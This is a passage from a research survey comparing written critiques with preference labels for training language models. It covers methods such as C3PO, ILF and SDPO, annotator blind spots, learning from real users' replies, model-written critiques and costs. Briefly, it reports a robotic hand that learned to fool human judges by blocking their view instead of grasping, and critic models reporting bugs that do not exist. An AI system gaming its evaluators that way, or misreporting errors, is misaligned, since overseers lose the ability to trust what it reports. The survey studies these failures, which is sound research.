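For each in-scope prompt, the model writes an answer and then revises it with the feedback in view. C3PO treats the revision as the preferred answer of a pair and trains on the pair with DPO, so a written comment becomes a set of preference labels. The near-scope prompts, which GPT-4 writes to resemble the in-scope ones, keep the model from applying the feedback to everything that looks similar. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing dataset. The full objective is

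loss = DPO loss (in scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (out of scope) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near scope)

where the imitation losses train the model to reproduce its own original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much they count.

Stephan and colleagues also work out how strongly the DPO part applies the feedback. Let π₋ be the model's original distribution over answers and π₊ its distribution when it revises with the feedback in view. With π₋ as the reference model, the best policy for the in-scope pairs is

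π(y|x) ∝ π₊(y|x)^(1/β) × π₋(y|x)^(1 − 1/β)

where β is the constant from preference training that sets the cost of moving away from the reference model. Suppose the model originally answers a Python question with code alone 20% of the time, and does so 80% of the time when it revises. With β = 1, the trained model gives code alone 80% of the time, exactly as if it had the feedback in view. With β = 2 the figure is 50%, and with β = 0.5 it is 98%. So when a user writes "too long", the amount of shortening depends partly on how the model interprets the phrase when it revises and partly on a setting the user never sees.

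C3PO reduced overgeneralization by 30% while following the feedback about as well as a model that had the feedback in its prompt. However, it relies on GPT-4 to determine where each comment applies from the comment alone. GPT-4 can reasonably guess that a rule about emails to the boss doesn't cover birthday cards, but the comment doesn't show whether the vegan lasagne was for a guest. In such cases, the developer would need the rest of the conversation or have to ask the user.

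### Errors that annotators cannot see

Annotators also fail to notice some faults, which affects labels as much as critiques. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked summaries written by a model and missed more than half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. It also describes a robotic hand that people judged from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object. The viewers couldn't tell the difference, so a written comment such as "good grasp" would have been as wrong as a label.

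Pairwise labels are particularly vulnerable when only a minority of judges notice a serious error, because the majority decides the comparison however much is at stake, as in the Pell Grant example. Wu deliberately reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, trained a small reward model on the result, and found that mistakes did the most damage on pairs that were hard to tell apart. The new reward model disagreed with the original one on 23% of unseen pairs when the reversals were on the clearest pairs, and on 40% when they were on the closest pairs. The second figure is nearly as high as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random. Annotators without the right expertise probably make most of their mistakes on pairs they find hard to tell apart.

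Written critiques have an advantage here, because one person who notices an error can point it out to everyone else. But this works against the practice of removing outliers. Suppose an answer contains a serious error that each of five annotators has a 40% chance of noticing. Suppose also that those who notice it all give the same low rating and the others all give the same high one. If the researchers then keep the three critiques with the closest ratings, the results are as follows:

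| Annotators who notice the error | Probability | Critiques that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | None mentions the error |
| One or two | 60% | None mentions the error |
| Three or more | 32% | All three mention the error |

At least one annotator notices the error 92% of the time, but a report of it survives the filter only 32% of the time. A single annotator with no filter would report it 40% of the time. The filter still makes sense if most outliers are careless, as HelpSteer3 found on inspection, but it does harm when the outlier is the only person who ran the code or looked up the date.

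The main remedy in HelpSteer3 is to hire annotators who know the subject. They needed a relevant degree for science prompts and a degree or experience in software engineering for programming prompts, and all could check facts online. This should make each annotator more likely to notice an error, although Wang, Zeng and colleagues don't measure by how much. A developer could also have a second person check an unusual critique before removing it, which is much easier than checking an unusual label because the critique identifies the supposed error. The next section covers another option, model-written critiques that draw an annotator's attention to possible errors.

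### The trade-off between richness and efficiency

Casper and colleagues argue that every type of feedback trades richness against efficiency. The more a judgement can express, the more work it takes to give or to use:

| Type of feedback | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | The most common type, and takes less thought than a score | Gives no precise measure of how strong the preference is |
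| Numerical score | Can express the strength of a judgement | Takes more thought, and people use the scale inconsistently |
| Category | Takes little effort | The categories on offer may not fit the answer |
| Corrected answer | Shows an improvement directly | Takes a lot of effort and depends on the annotator's skill |
| Language feedback | Conveys a lot of information and reduces ambiguity | Hard to turn into a reward |

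Casper and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, meaning that better practice can ease it but not remove it as long as developers train a reward model on human feedback and optimize a policy against that model. They say it is hard to infer a reward from written feedback because people express themselves imprecisely and usage differs between cultures. "Quite good", for example, is often fainter praise in Britain than in the United States. When they wrote in 2023, nobody had yet applied the existing techniques for inferring rewards from language to large language models. Researchers have since begun to do so with the reward models described earlier, which learn from written reasons. ILF doesn't need to infer a reward from the critique, but the refiner still has to interpret the critique correctly.

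HelpSteer3 reduces the imprecision by having every annotator write in English and begin with one of five fixed ratings, but annotators may still understand the same phrase differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used one vendor for the general, science and programming prompts and another for the multilingual ones. The first vendor's annotators mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while the second vendor's more often chose "slightly better", so many of their pairs averaged out to a tie. The researchers suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would have left less difference between the answers.

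## Can users' replies or model-written critiques stand in for paid annotators?

Chatbot users already comment on the answers they get. The man with the beach date might read summary B and reply, "You left out that it's my first date", which is the critique a paid annotator would have written. He also knows better than any annotator what he wanted. But he isn't writing for a training set, so he may add a new request, thank the model for a bad answer or complain about a good one. Language models can also write any number of critiques, but they may miss the same errors as the model being trained.

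### How often do users give feedback?

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again with feedback, such as a request for more detail. Excluding each conversation's opening message, which can't contain feedback, raises the share to about 36%. After the fifth turn, it is 83%. Only 1.25% of all messages were praise.

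Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read conversations themselves for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found much more feedback. In 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The sample is small, and Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing as feedback, whereas GPT-4o counted a substantially reworded request as a new one.

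Detecting feedback automatically also introduces errors. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their own labels, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Praise was risky training data. One of the two collections, LMSYS, comes from a site where people try out and compare chatbots. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than random prompts, and many came from users who were trying to get harmful answers and encouraged the model when it complied. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward harmful ones too.

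### Training on real conversations

Jin and colleagues' main method turns users' replies into preference pairs. The model uses the reply to rewrite its answer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt also includes a "persona", a summary of what the user seemed to want in earlier conversations. A reward model discards rewrites that score lower than the original, and a second filter removes other low-quality examples.

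They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as the user would. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. When trained on answers it had regenerated without seeing the user's reply, it won 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the feedback. On two standard benchmarks, the feedback added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

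The filters mattered more. Training on the rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filters and 2.5 without them. Reward models usually learn from preference labels, so this method still relies on labels to decide which replies to trust. The experiment may understate the value of the replies. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama, so some complaints may have concerned faults the new answers didn't have.

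A second method used the replies only to build the persona. Llama wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model given the persona picked the best and the worst as a training pair. The resulting model won 51.3% of comparisons, almost as many as the model trained on rewrites. In a study with ten people, both models beat the original Llama in more than 70% of comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply SDPO, the self-distillation method described earlier, to whatever the user writes next, so they need neither a rewrite nor a reward model. They trained mainly on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. They also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat.

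| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

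AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge, IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The clearest loss was on hard maths and coding prompts, where the smaller model's score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The larger model's did too, but only when it trained on random conversations. Gains with two Olmo 3 models were all below two points.

The answers in the logs came from older OpenAI models, and finetuning Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers.

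SDPO also adapted to individual users in simulations. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who preferred concise, casual answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original model in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

### Is the feedback noisy, or do judges miss its value?

Liu and colleagues doubt that the content of users' replies helps much. Where users had objected to an older chatbot's answer, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new ones, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the objection. A reward model given only the request as context scored the answer written with feedback higher 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the objection, the figure rose to 48%, so even then the feedback showed no advantage.

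They then finetuned two small models on 20,000 answers of each kind, drawn from either LMSYS or WildChat:

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without feedback | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, without feedback | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna 7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral 7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna 7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
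| WildChat, Mistral 7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with one follow-up each. It hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. Vicuna ended below 26.0, its score before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If a user asks for a lasagne recipe and later wants it vegan, this training teaches the model to answer the first message with the vegan recipe.

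Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users' replies are useful but that automatic judges fail to detect this. They took 500 hard questions with answers by o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error into the answers: swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, changing a name or number, or reversing a condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account.

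Gemini also wrote three replies to each faulty answer in the style of a hurried user. From vaguest to most specific, they rejected the answer ("Nope."), pointed to the problem ("Check your if statement."), or gave the correction ("It should be True, not False."). Two models then revised the answers with or without a reply, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

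| What the reply contained | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a reply of just "wrong" gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. The two middle rows use a smaller sample, so the differences between rows are approximate. A vague reply could also do harm. For one type of error, swapped causes and effects, Gemini repaired 79.6% when told only that it was wrong and 84.8% when told nothing.

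Don-Yehiya and colleagues had one model find critical replies in real chat logs and another decide whether following each one would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The second model approved 47.9% of the replies, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. The rest of the replies were therefore too personal or subjective for general training, even if they were right for the users who gave them. Liu and colleagues did not filter replies this way, which could explain part of their poor results.

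On 1,000 real cases, replies raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the reply, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's version without feedback 55.4% of the time and the version with feedback 32.5%. The researchers then looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not:

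| Revisions by | Judge chose the corrected answer, inserted errors | Judge chose the corrected answer, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 54.0% |

The judge can detect the inserted errors, since it chose o3's original answer over the faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time. But it apparently misses an error when the answers also differ in other ways. Revisions made with feedback contained more substantive changes, while those made without it more often changed tone or formatting, and the judge seems to have favored those changes.

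The results for inserted errors are fairly solid, because the errors were known and human annotators mostly agreed with the judge on which revisions fixed them (a kappa of 0.81). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, on 63 answers. Kappa is often low when nearly all verdicts are the same. If the annotator and the judge had each called 89% of the answers fixed, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 85%, compared with 80% by chance. Even so, the rise from 70% to 89% is a rough estimate.

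The test on real conversations also measures whether a revision did what the user asked, not whether it improved the answer. If a user wrongly insists that an answer is false and the model gives in, the revision can count as a success. If the user's reply adds a wish that wasn't in the original request, a judge who can't see the reply may reasonably prefer the unrevised answer.

Both studies may be right, because they test different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that models can use replies to correct an answer, and that comparisons by a model judge can hide the improvement, but they didn't train a model. Liu and colleagues did, and found that training a model to imitate answers to every kind of complaint can make it worse at detailed requests. Judge bias could explain why their reward model so rarely chose the version written with feedback, but so could their design, since only that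 version was written with a weak chatbot's old answer in context. Judge bias is a less plausible explanation for the WildBench scores, because the trained models were answering new questions, with no user corrections for the judge to overlook.

### Polite users and failures they cannot see

In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp tested what happens when a model keeps learning from users for weeks. Small Qwen3 models worked through 30 tasks a day, and each night Kongsilp finetuned them on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In most experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped in a simulated online store for a simulated user who reacted to each result. Kongsilp measured progress on a separate set of shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

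When the model's attempts were judged by the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's reaction, the score peaked at 52 in the first week and had fallen to 5 after a year.

Kongsilp then had a separate model with fixed weights judge approval from the user's reaction alone. With one version of this model, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day. Each had learned from failures where the user gave up politely. One user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left without buying anything, and the fixed model rated this as full approval.

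A stricter version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. The strict reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when using the true outcome to select them. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few examples caused the decline.

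In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had changed their booking. They sincerely thanked the agent after failures, and 80% of the attempts that the reader accepted had failed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It fell to 13% when attempts were judged by their true outcome instead. With three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant.

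The experiments used small models and simulated users, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase before it ran out of steps. The method also reduces a reaction mainly to approval or disapproval, so it doesn't test how much a model can learn from a detailed reply. But methods that use the full text face the same problem when users praise a failure they can't see.

### How good are models as critics?

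Chen and colleagues compared human critiques with critiques by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, in their ILF experiments on short Python programs. They examined 50 critiques from each source in detail. All the programs had failed their tests.

| | Human critiques | InstructGPT critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs addressed, on average | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Length in words, on average | 69 | 24 |
| Gave no correction, for instance "Great job!" | 0% | 14% |
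| Unrelated to the program | 0% | 8% |

Policies trained with InstructGPT's critiques solved far fewer test tasks than the one trained with human critiques. Extending InstructGPT's feedback to as many as 200 tasks helped a little, but not enough to match the results from human critiques.

This comparison favours the human critics because the researchers checked the human critiques and kept only the correct ones. InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the refinements, so the lower scores could have come from either. The refinements were often right even when the critique was wrong. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

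A model can also help a person write the critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators look for flaws in answers with or without critiques from a model. Annotators with critiques found more flaws of every severity, in about the same time per answer. The increase was largest for minor flaws and missing content, and smaller for inaccuracies. Annotators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that annotators accepted them too readily. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that larger models were better at criticizing their own work, and that size improved their critiques more than their summaries.

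OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, people inserted mistakes into code ChatGPT had written, then wrote critiques as if they had just found those mistakes. This gives the critic examples with at least one known error.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested such critics on code containing ChatGPT's own errors. Judges preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid code reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", though most of that data wasn't code.

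However, the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people reviewing code with CriticGPT did better than those without it 60% of the time. It also reports that OpenAI had begun work on adding such critics to its labelling process.

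Invented errors become a bigger problem as the policy improves. Suppose a critic reports a bug in 80% of faulty programs and in 20% of correct ones. If half of all programs are faulty, 80% of its reports concern a faulty program. If the policy improves until only 5% are faulty, that share falls to 17%, even though the critic's error rates haven't changed. A refiner that acted on the other 83% of reports would be changing programs that already worked.

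More recent models still overlook points that people make, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the reward-model studies described earlier.

### When the critic and the learner share blind spots

A critic helps most when it catches errors the policy missed. If one model has both roles, or the two models learned from similar data, the false belief that causes an error can also keep the critic from catching it. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, 15 through careless mistakes and 5 because of false beliefs. When it reviews its answers, it may catch all 15 careless mistakes and approve the other 5 wrong answers. Training on its critiques could then remove the careless mistakes, and the model would find no errors even though 5 answers were still wrong.

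Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some evidence that a model critic is less reliable on the errors where the policy most needs help. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the inserted error. Gemini chose the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair without help, and 72.2% for errors it could repair only with a user's correction. Some errors may be hard for every model, so the result doesn't prove that repairing and judging fail for the same reason.

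A critic's sharing a weakness with the policy matters less if some of the evidence comes from outside both models. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), the same model writes, criticizes and repairs a program, but the critique prompt includes the error messages from running the code. These can reveal a crash that the model may have missed. The unit tests in ILF provide similar evidence later, when they are used to reject refinements that don't work.

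Tests only cover the cases that somebody thought to include, so a program in ILF can pass all three of its tests and still fail on an empty list. The beach summary has no test, and if a critic treats the first date as unimportant, its critiques will never point out that the summary leaves it out. The outside evidence then has to come from a person, either an annotator who has read the post or the man who wrote it.

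## What does each kind of feedback cost?

When people supply the feedback, developers pay mostly for the annotators' time. An annotator has to read the prompt and the answer before either writing a critique or choosing a label. The extra cost of a critique therefore depends on how long the writing takes compared with the reading, and on whether the developer can use the critique more than once.

### Published prices and times

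Published prices for a human preference label range from about ten cents to more than a dollar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for ten seconds to five minutes of work. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour and got 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 scores for $1,000, or about $0.17 per judgement. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) puts a label for two Reddit summaries at $0.67, based on a commercial price per word. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate $1.30 per label, based on what another project paid crowdworkers.

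Critiques vary even more in how long they take. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators took a median of 82 seconds over a task that included writing a short comment on a story. For *MINT* (2023), a benchmark that tests models over several turns, annotators took an average of 96 seconds to comment on a model's attempt at a problem. The paper estimates the cost at about $90 per 100 comments, using the average US private-sector wage. The code reviewers hired by McAleese and colleagues took a median of around fifty minutes per critique, including time to run the code and consult manuals. At $18 an hour, these tasks would cost between 40 cents and $15 each.

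Edits and demonstrations can be expensive too. *Triospect* (2026) reports a cost of about $2,000 for 250 edited texts, or $8 each, but the editors had to change more than half of every text. The expert editors in *Beemo* (2024) earned $20 an hour on average. Neither project collected its edits to train a model on feedback. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a cost of about $20,000 for 22,000 demonstrations of computer tasks, or roughly 90 cents each, recorded at ten an hour.

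In the main ILF experiment, Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on labels, critiques, ideal summaries and human evaluations together, with no separate price given for critiques. That is $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts, which is an upper limit on the combined cost of one label, one critique and one summary.

### Two kinds of feedback on the same task

These prices don't show what a critique costs relative to a label, because wages, tasks and standards differ too much between projects. Studies that timed both kinds of feedback on the same material are more informative.

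In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues gave one group of workers two tasks on long answers to factual questions. In one, workers compared all six pairs among four answers. In the other, they marked and classified every error in a single answer, then rewrote it to correct the errors. Each task took about six minutes and paid $1.65 per question, so a comparison cost about 28 cents and an annotated, corrected answer cost six times as much. But the six comparisons overlap. A worker who prefers A to B and B to C will nearly always prefer A to C, so a developer learns less from the six labels than from six labels on unrelated pairs. In an earlier project, people took about 15 minutes to write each answer from scratch.

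*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller difference. Annotators read a source document and two long answers, then chose the better answer. In the full procedure, they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and could add comments in their own words. This took only 9% longer than choosing alone, because annotators spent most of their time reading and comparing.

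In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators compared short chatbot conversations, then watched a replay of their own work and explained their reasoning aloud. The explanations took about five times as long as the choices.

| Study | Label alone | Richer feedback | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1 minute per pair | 6 minutes for marked errors and a corrected answer | 6 |
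| CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 seconds | 455 seconds, including the label | 1.09 |
| He and colleagues, helpfulness task | 57 seconds | 333 seconds, including the label | 5.8 |

None of these results directly measures the effort of writing the one-sentence critique in the beach example. Ticking reasons takes less effort than writing them, and a spoken account of the whole decision is much longer than one sentence. But the results suggest that a critique adds proportionally less effort when the answers are long.

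One reading can also produce several training examples. The model in the CH-Wang experiment rewrote each disliked passage separately, and each rewrite formed a new preference pair with the version before it. Each annotation produced 10.4 pairs on average, at about 44 seconds per pair, though CH-Wang and colleagues warn that the pairs may not be equally useful. Similarly, annotators in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) named their own criteria and compared the same two robot videos on each, which took less time per label than giving a single overall preference.

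### What can developers use again?

A reward model fitted to a fixed set of preference labels can score any number of new answers, but in basic ILF, every answer to be refined needs its own critique. If a critique takes five minutes at $18 an hour, it costs $1.50, and critiques for 100,000 answers would cost $150,000.

Training a model to write critiques removes this difference. Suppose a developer buys 12,000 critiques for $18,000, the same number that EnGRICH spread over 60,000 pairs, and trains a critic on them. Each further critique costs only the computing needed to generate it, so the critic becomes cheaper than human critiques once the developer has more than about 12,000 answers to refine. A reward model trained on written reasons has the same advantage, since it can score new answers without new written reasons.

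In the HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues trained one model on human critiques of about 80,000 answers and another on human edits. They used these models to revise answers to about 22,000 prompts, then finetuned other models on the results, without asking people to critique the new answers. Llama 3.3 70B's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Most of that gain probably came from copying a stronger model, Nemotron 70B, which wrote the first drafts and scored 85.0 by itself. Nemotron's own score rose to 88.4 after training on the revised answers. A reward model also helped choose those answers, so even this smaller gain didn't come from the critiques alone.

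A person can also write one comment for a whole class of mistakes. In *Memento No More* (2025), an expert identifies a type of mistake, writes instructions that let a model find other instances of it, and writes a hint that applies to them all. The expert spent about 19 minutes on each finished hint, only two of them writing it and the rest finding the mistake and checking that the instructions and the hint worked. For one set of office tasks, 24 hints took 7.6 hours.

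Preference labels also need replacing as the policy changes, because the reward model trained on them becomes less reliable. Lambert says one of the two main challenges with preference data is that it needs labels on the current model's own answers. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting more than a million comparisons in weekly batches as the models improved.

### The break-even point

Suppose one critique improves the model as much as k labels. It is worth buying if

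cost of a critique < k × cost of a label

If a label takes one minute at $18 an hour, it costs $0.30, so a $1.50 critique is the better purchase only if it is as useful as more than five labels. A budget of $3,000 buys 10,000 labels or 2,000 critiques. If each critique is as useful as eight labels (k = 8), the critiques are worth 16,000 labels and are the better purchase. If k = 3, they are worth only 6,000, and the labels are the better purchase.

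When the annotator gives a label anyway, the developer only has to compare the extra cost of the text with its extra benefit. At the 9% overhead that CH-Wang and colleagues measured, adding feedback is worthwhile if it is as useful as a tenth of a label. The spoken explanations would have to be as useful as nearly five labels.

The value of k is highest when more labels of the same kind couldn't resolve an ambiguity, as in the earlier accuracy-and-length example. It can be close to zero when a comment is vague.

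### Checking and discarding

These prices apply only if every item is usable. A better measure is the total cost of writing and checking each item, divided by the share of items the developer keeps. In *HRLAIF* (2024), for example, each human-labelled pair cost ¥6.3 because three annotators judged it.

The table uses the same wage and times. It assumes that checking a critique takes one minute and that developers discard a quarter of the critiques. In the last row, five annotators critique each answer and developers keep three of the critiques, much as in HelpSteer3. Those three count as one item because they lead to one refinement, and developers discard a quarter of the answers rather than of the critiques.

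| Procedure | Cost per usable label | Cost per usable critique | k needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator for each, nothing checked | $0.30 | $1.50 | 5 |
| One annotator for each, critiques checked | $0.30 | $2.40 | 8 |
| Three annotators per label, critiques checked | $0.90 | $2.40 | 2.7 |
| Three annotators per label, five per critiqued answer | $0.90 | $10.00 | 11.1 |

Quality control can therefore favour either kind of feedback. Critiques look best in the third row, where labels need several votes but critiques need only a quick check, since a reader can often see whether a summary omits the first date. They look worst when several people have to critique the same answer. In the last two rows, k compares a critique with a majority vote, which is more reliable than a single label, so a critique has to achieve more for the same k.

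### Computing costs

The methods also differ in how much computing they add, and in whether they add it during training or every time someone uses the model:

| Method | Extra computing | When |
|---|---|---|
| ILF, as used for summaries | 5 refinements and 25 scoring passes per critique | Once per training example |
| SDPO | One scoring pass with the feedback in view | Each answer during training |
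| RLTF-SD | One more generated answer | Each first attempt during training |
| MulFeRL | Up to 16 more attempts, plus critiques | Problems where the first 8 attempts fail |
| Best-of-64 | 63 more answers and 64 scores | Every request |

ILF needs 25 scoring passes because it scores each of five refinements with five wordings of the selector's question. For a 500-token post with a 50-token summary and a 50-token critique, refining and scoring would cost about a tenth of a cent per critique at the commercial rates for a small model that Banerjee and colleagues used ($0.05 per million tokens read and $0.08 per million written). Even with a model 100 times as expensive, the computing would cost about ten cents, far less than a $1.50 human critique.

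Finetuning a small model is also cheap. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that finetuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor rented at $1.75 an hour. That is about $0.0002 per example, compared with the paper's estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for human annotation.

Best-of-64 costs more over time because it generates and scores 64 answers for every request. Under the same assumptions and a reward model of the same size, a million summaries would cost about $3,600 instead of $29. The difference would pay for roughly 2,400 human critiques. Developers can avoid this recurring cost by finetuning the policy on the selected answers, as in rejection sampling.

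Critiquing and editing at the time of use can be even more expensive. Wang and colleagues got their best HelpSteer3 results from eight drafts per prompt, each with 16 useful critiques and an edit. They estimate that this takes about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer, but they seem to count only the drafts and edits. To get 16 useful critiques per draft, they generated 64, because most suggested no improvements. If these were as long as the human critiques, which averaged 438 characters, the whole process would produce more than 100 times as much text as a single answer. Much of the work can run in parallel, so users would wait only about twice as long.

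### When models write the feedback

In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that a GPT-4 label for a pair of Reddit summaries cost $0.06, about a tenth of the cost of a human label. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues paid about $0.0006 per judgement on a similar task, using the open model Qwen3-32B. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, so the total cost per pair was $0.0194 for summaries and $0.0102 for general helpfulness. The votes made up about 99% of the cost, and generating the prompts and answers made up the rest.

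People can take several times as long to write a reason as to pick the better response. This difference nearly disappears for models, because a model judge often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* already included a written rationale of about 61 tokens. The break-even value of k is therefore close to one for model-written feedback, and the choice between critiques and preference labels depends on whether the critiques are good enough.

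Checking then becomes the largest expense. A one-minute human check at $0.30 costs 500 times as much as one of these model judgements. On tasks with known answers, developers can replace human checks with more computation. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) had a model revise its answer ten times with each critique, and kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. This threshold removes some critiques that the model ignored while finding the right answer by itself. Crowdworkers then checked samples of the remaining data and found that 1.2% was of low quality.

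Banerjee and colleagues also compared preference pairs from people with synthetic pairs from models for a given budget. For $1,000, they could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both, but the gains levelled off after a few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic-data results on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. Training also taught the models to imitate the preferred answers in each dataset, so the results reflect the quality of the answers as well as the labels. A language model judged the results, though it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

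Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources usually gave worse results than spending it all on the better one. Human labels may be more useful for guiding automatic curation than as a small share of a mixed dataset. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people helped verify fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods curated tens of millions more. The paper reports that the human work covered only a couple of percent of the final data but produced most of the improvement.

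## Which works better when the two are compared?

A fair comparison of language feedback and preference labels would change as little as possible besides the feedback. Two copies of the same model would train on the same prompts, with feedback from the same annotators. The two sets of feedback would cost the same in total, so there would usually be fewer critiques than labels. Each model would get the same number of attempts at each test prompt, and the same judges would compare the answers. The judges should not have supplied the feedback and should preferably be people, since model judges can overlook corrections that users asked for. The training methods have to differ because labels and critiques can't be used in the same way, so each kind of feedback should get the best method available for it.

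Six studies come closest to this comparison. Scheurer and colleagues and CH-Wang and colleagues compare language feedback with labels from people. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) compares ALT, which puts the feedback in the model's prompt during training, with reinforcement learning from a reward model's scores. The other three compare newer text-based methods with GRPO, which learns from scalar rewards. The table shows what each study kept the same for both methods.

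| Study | Rival to language feedback | Prompts | Source of feedback | Cost | Starting model | Attempts at test time | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
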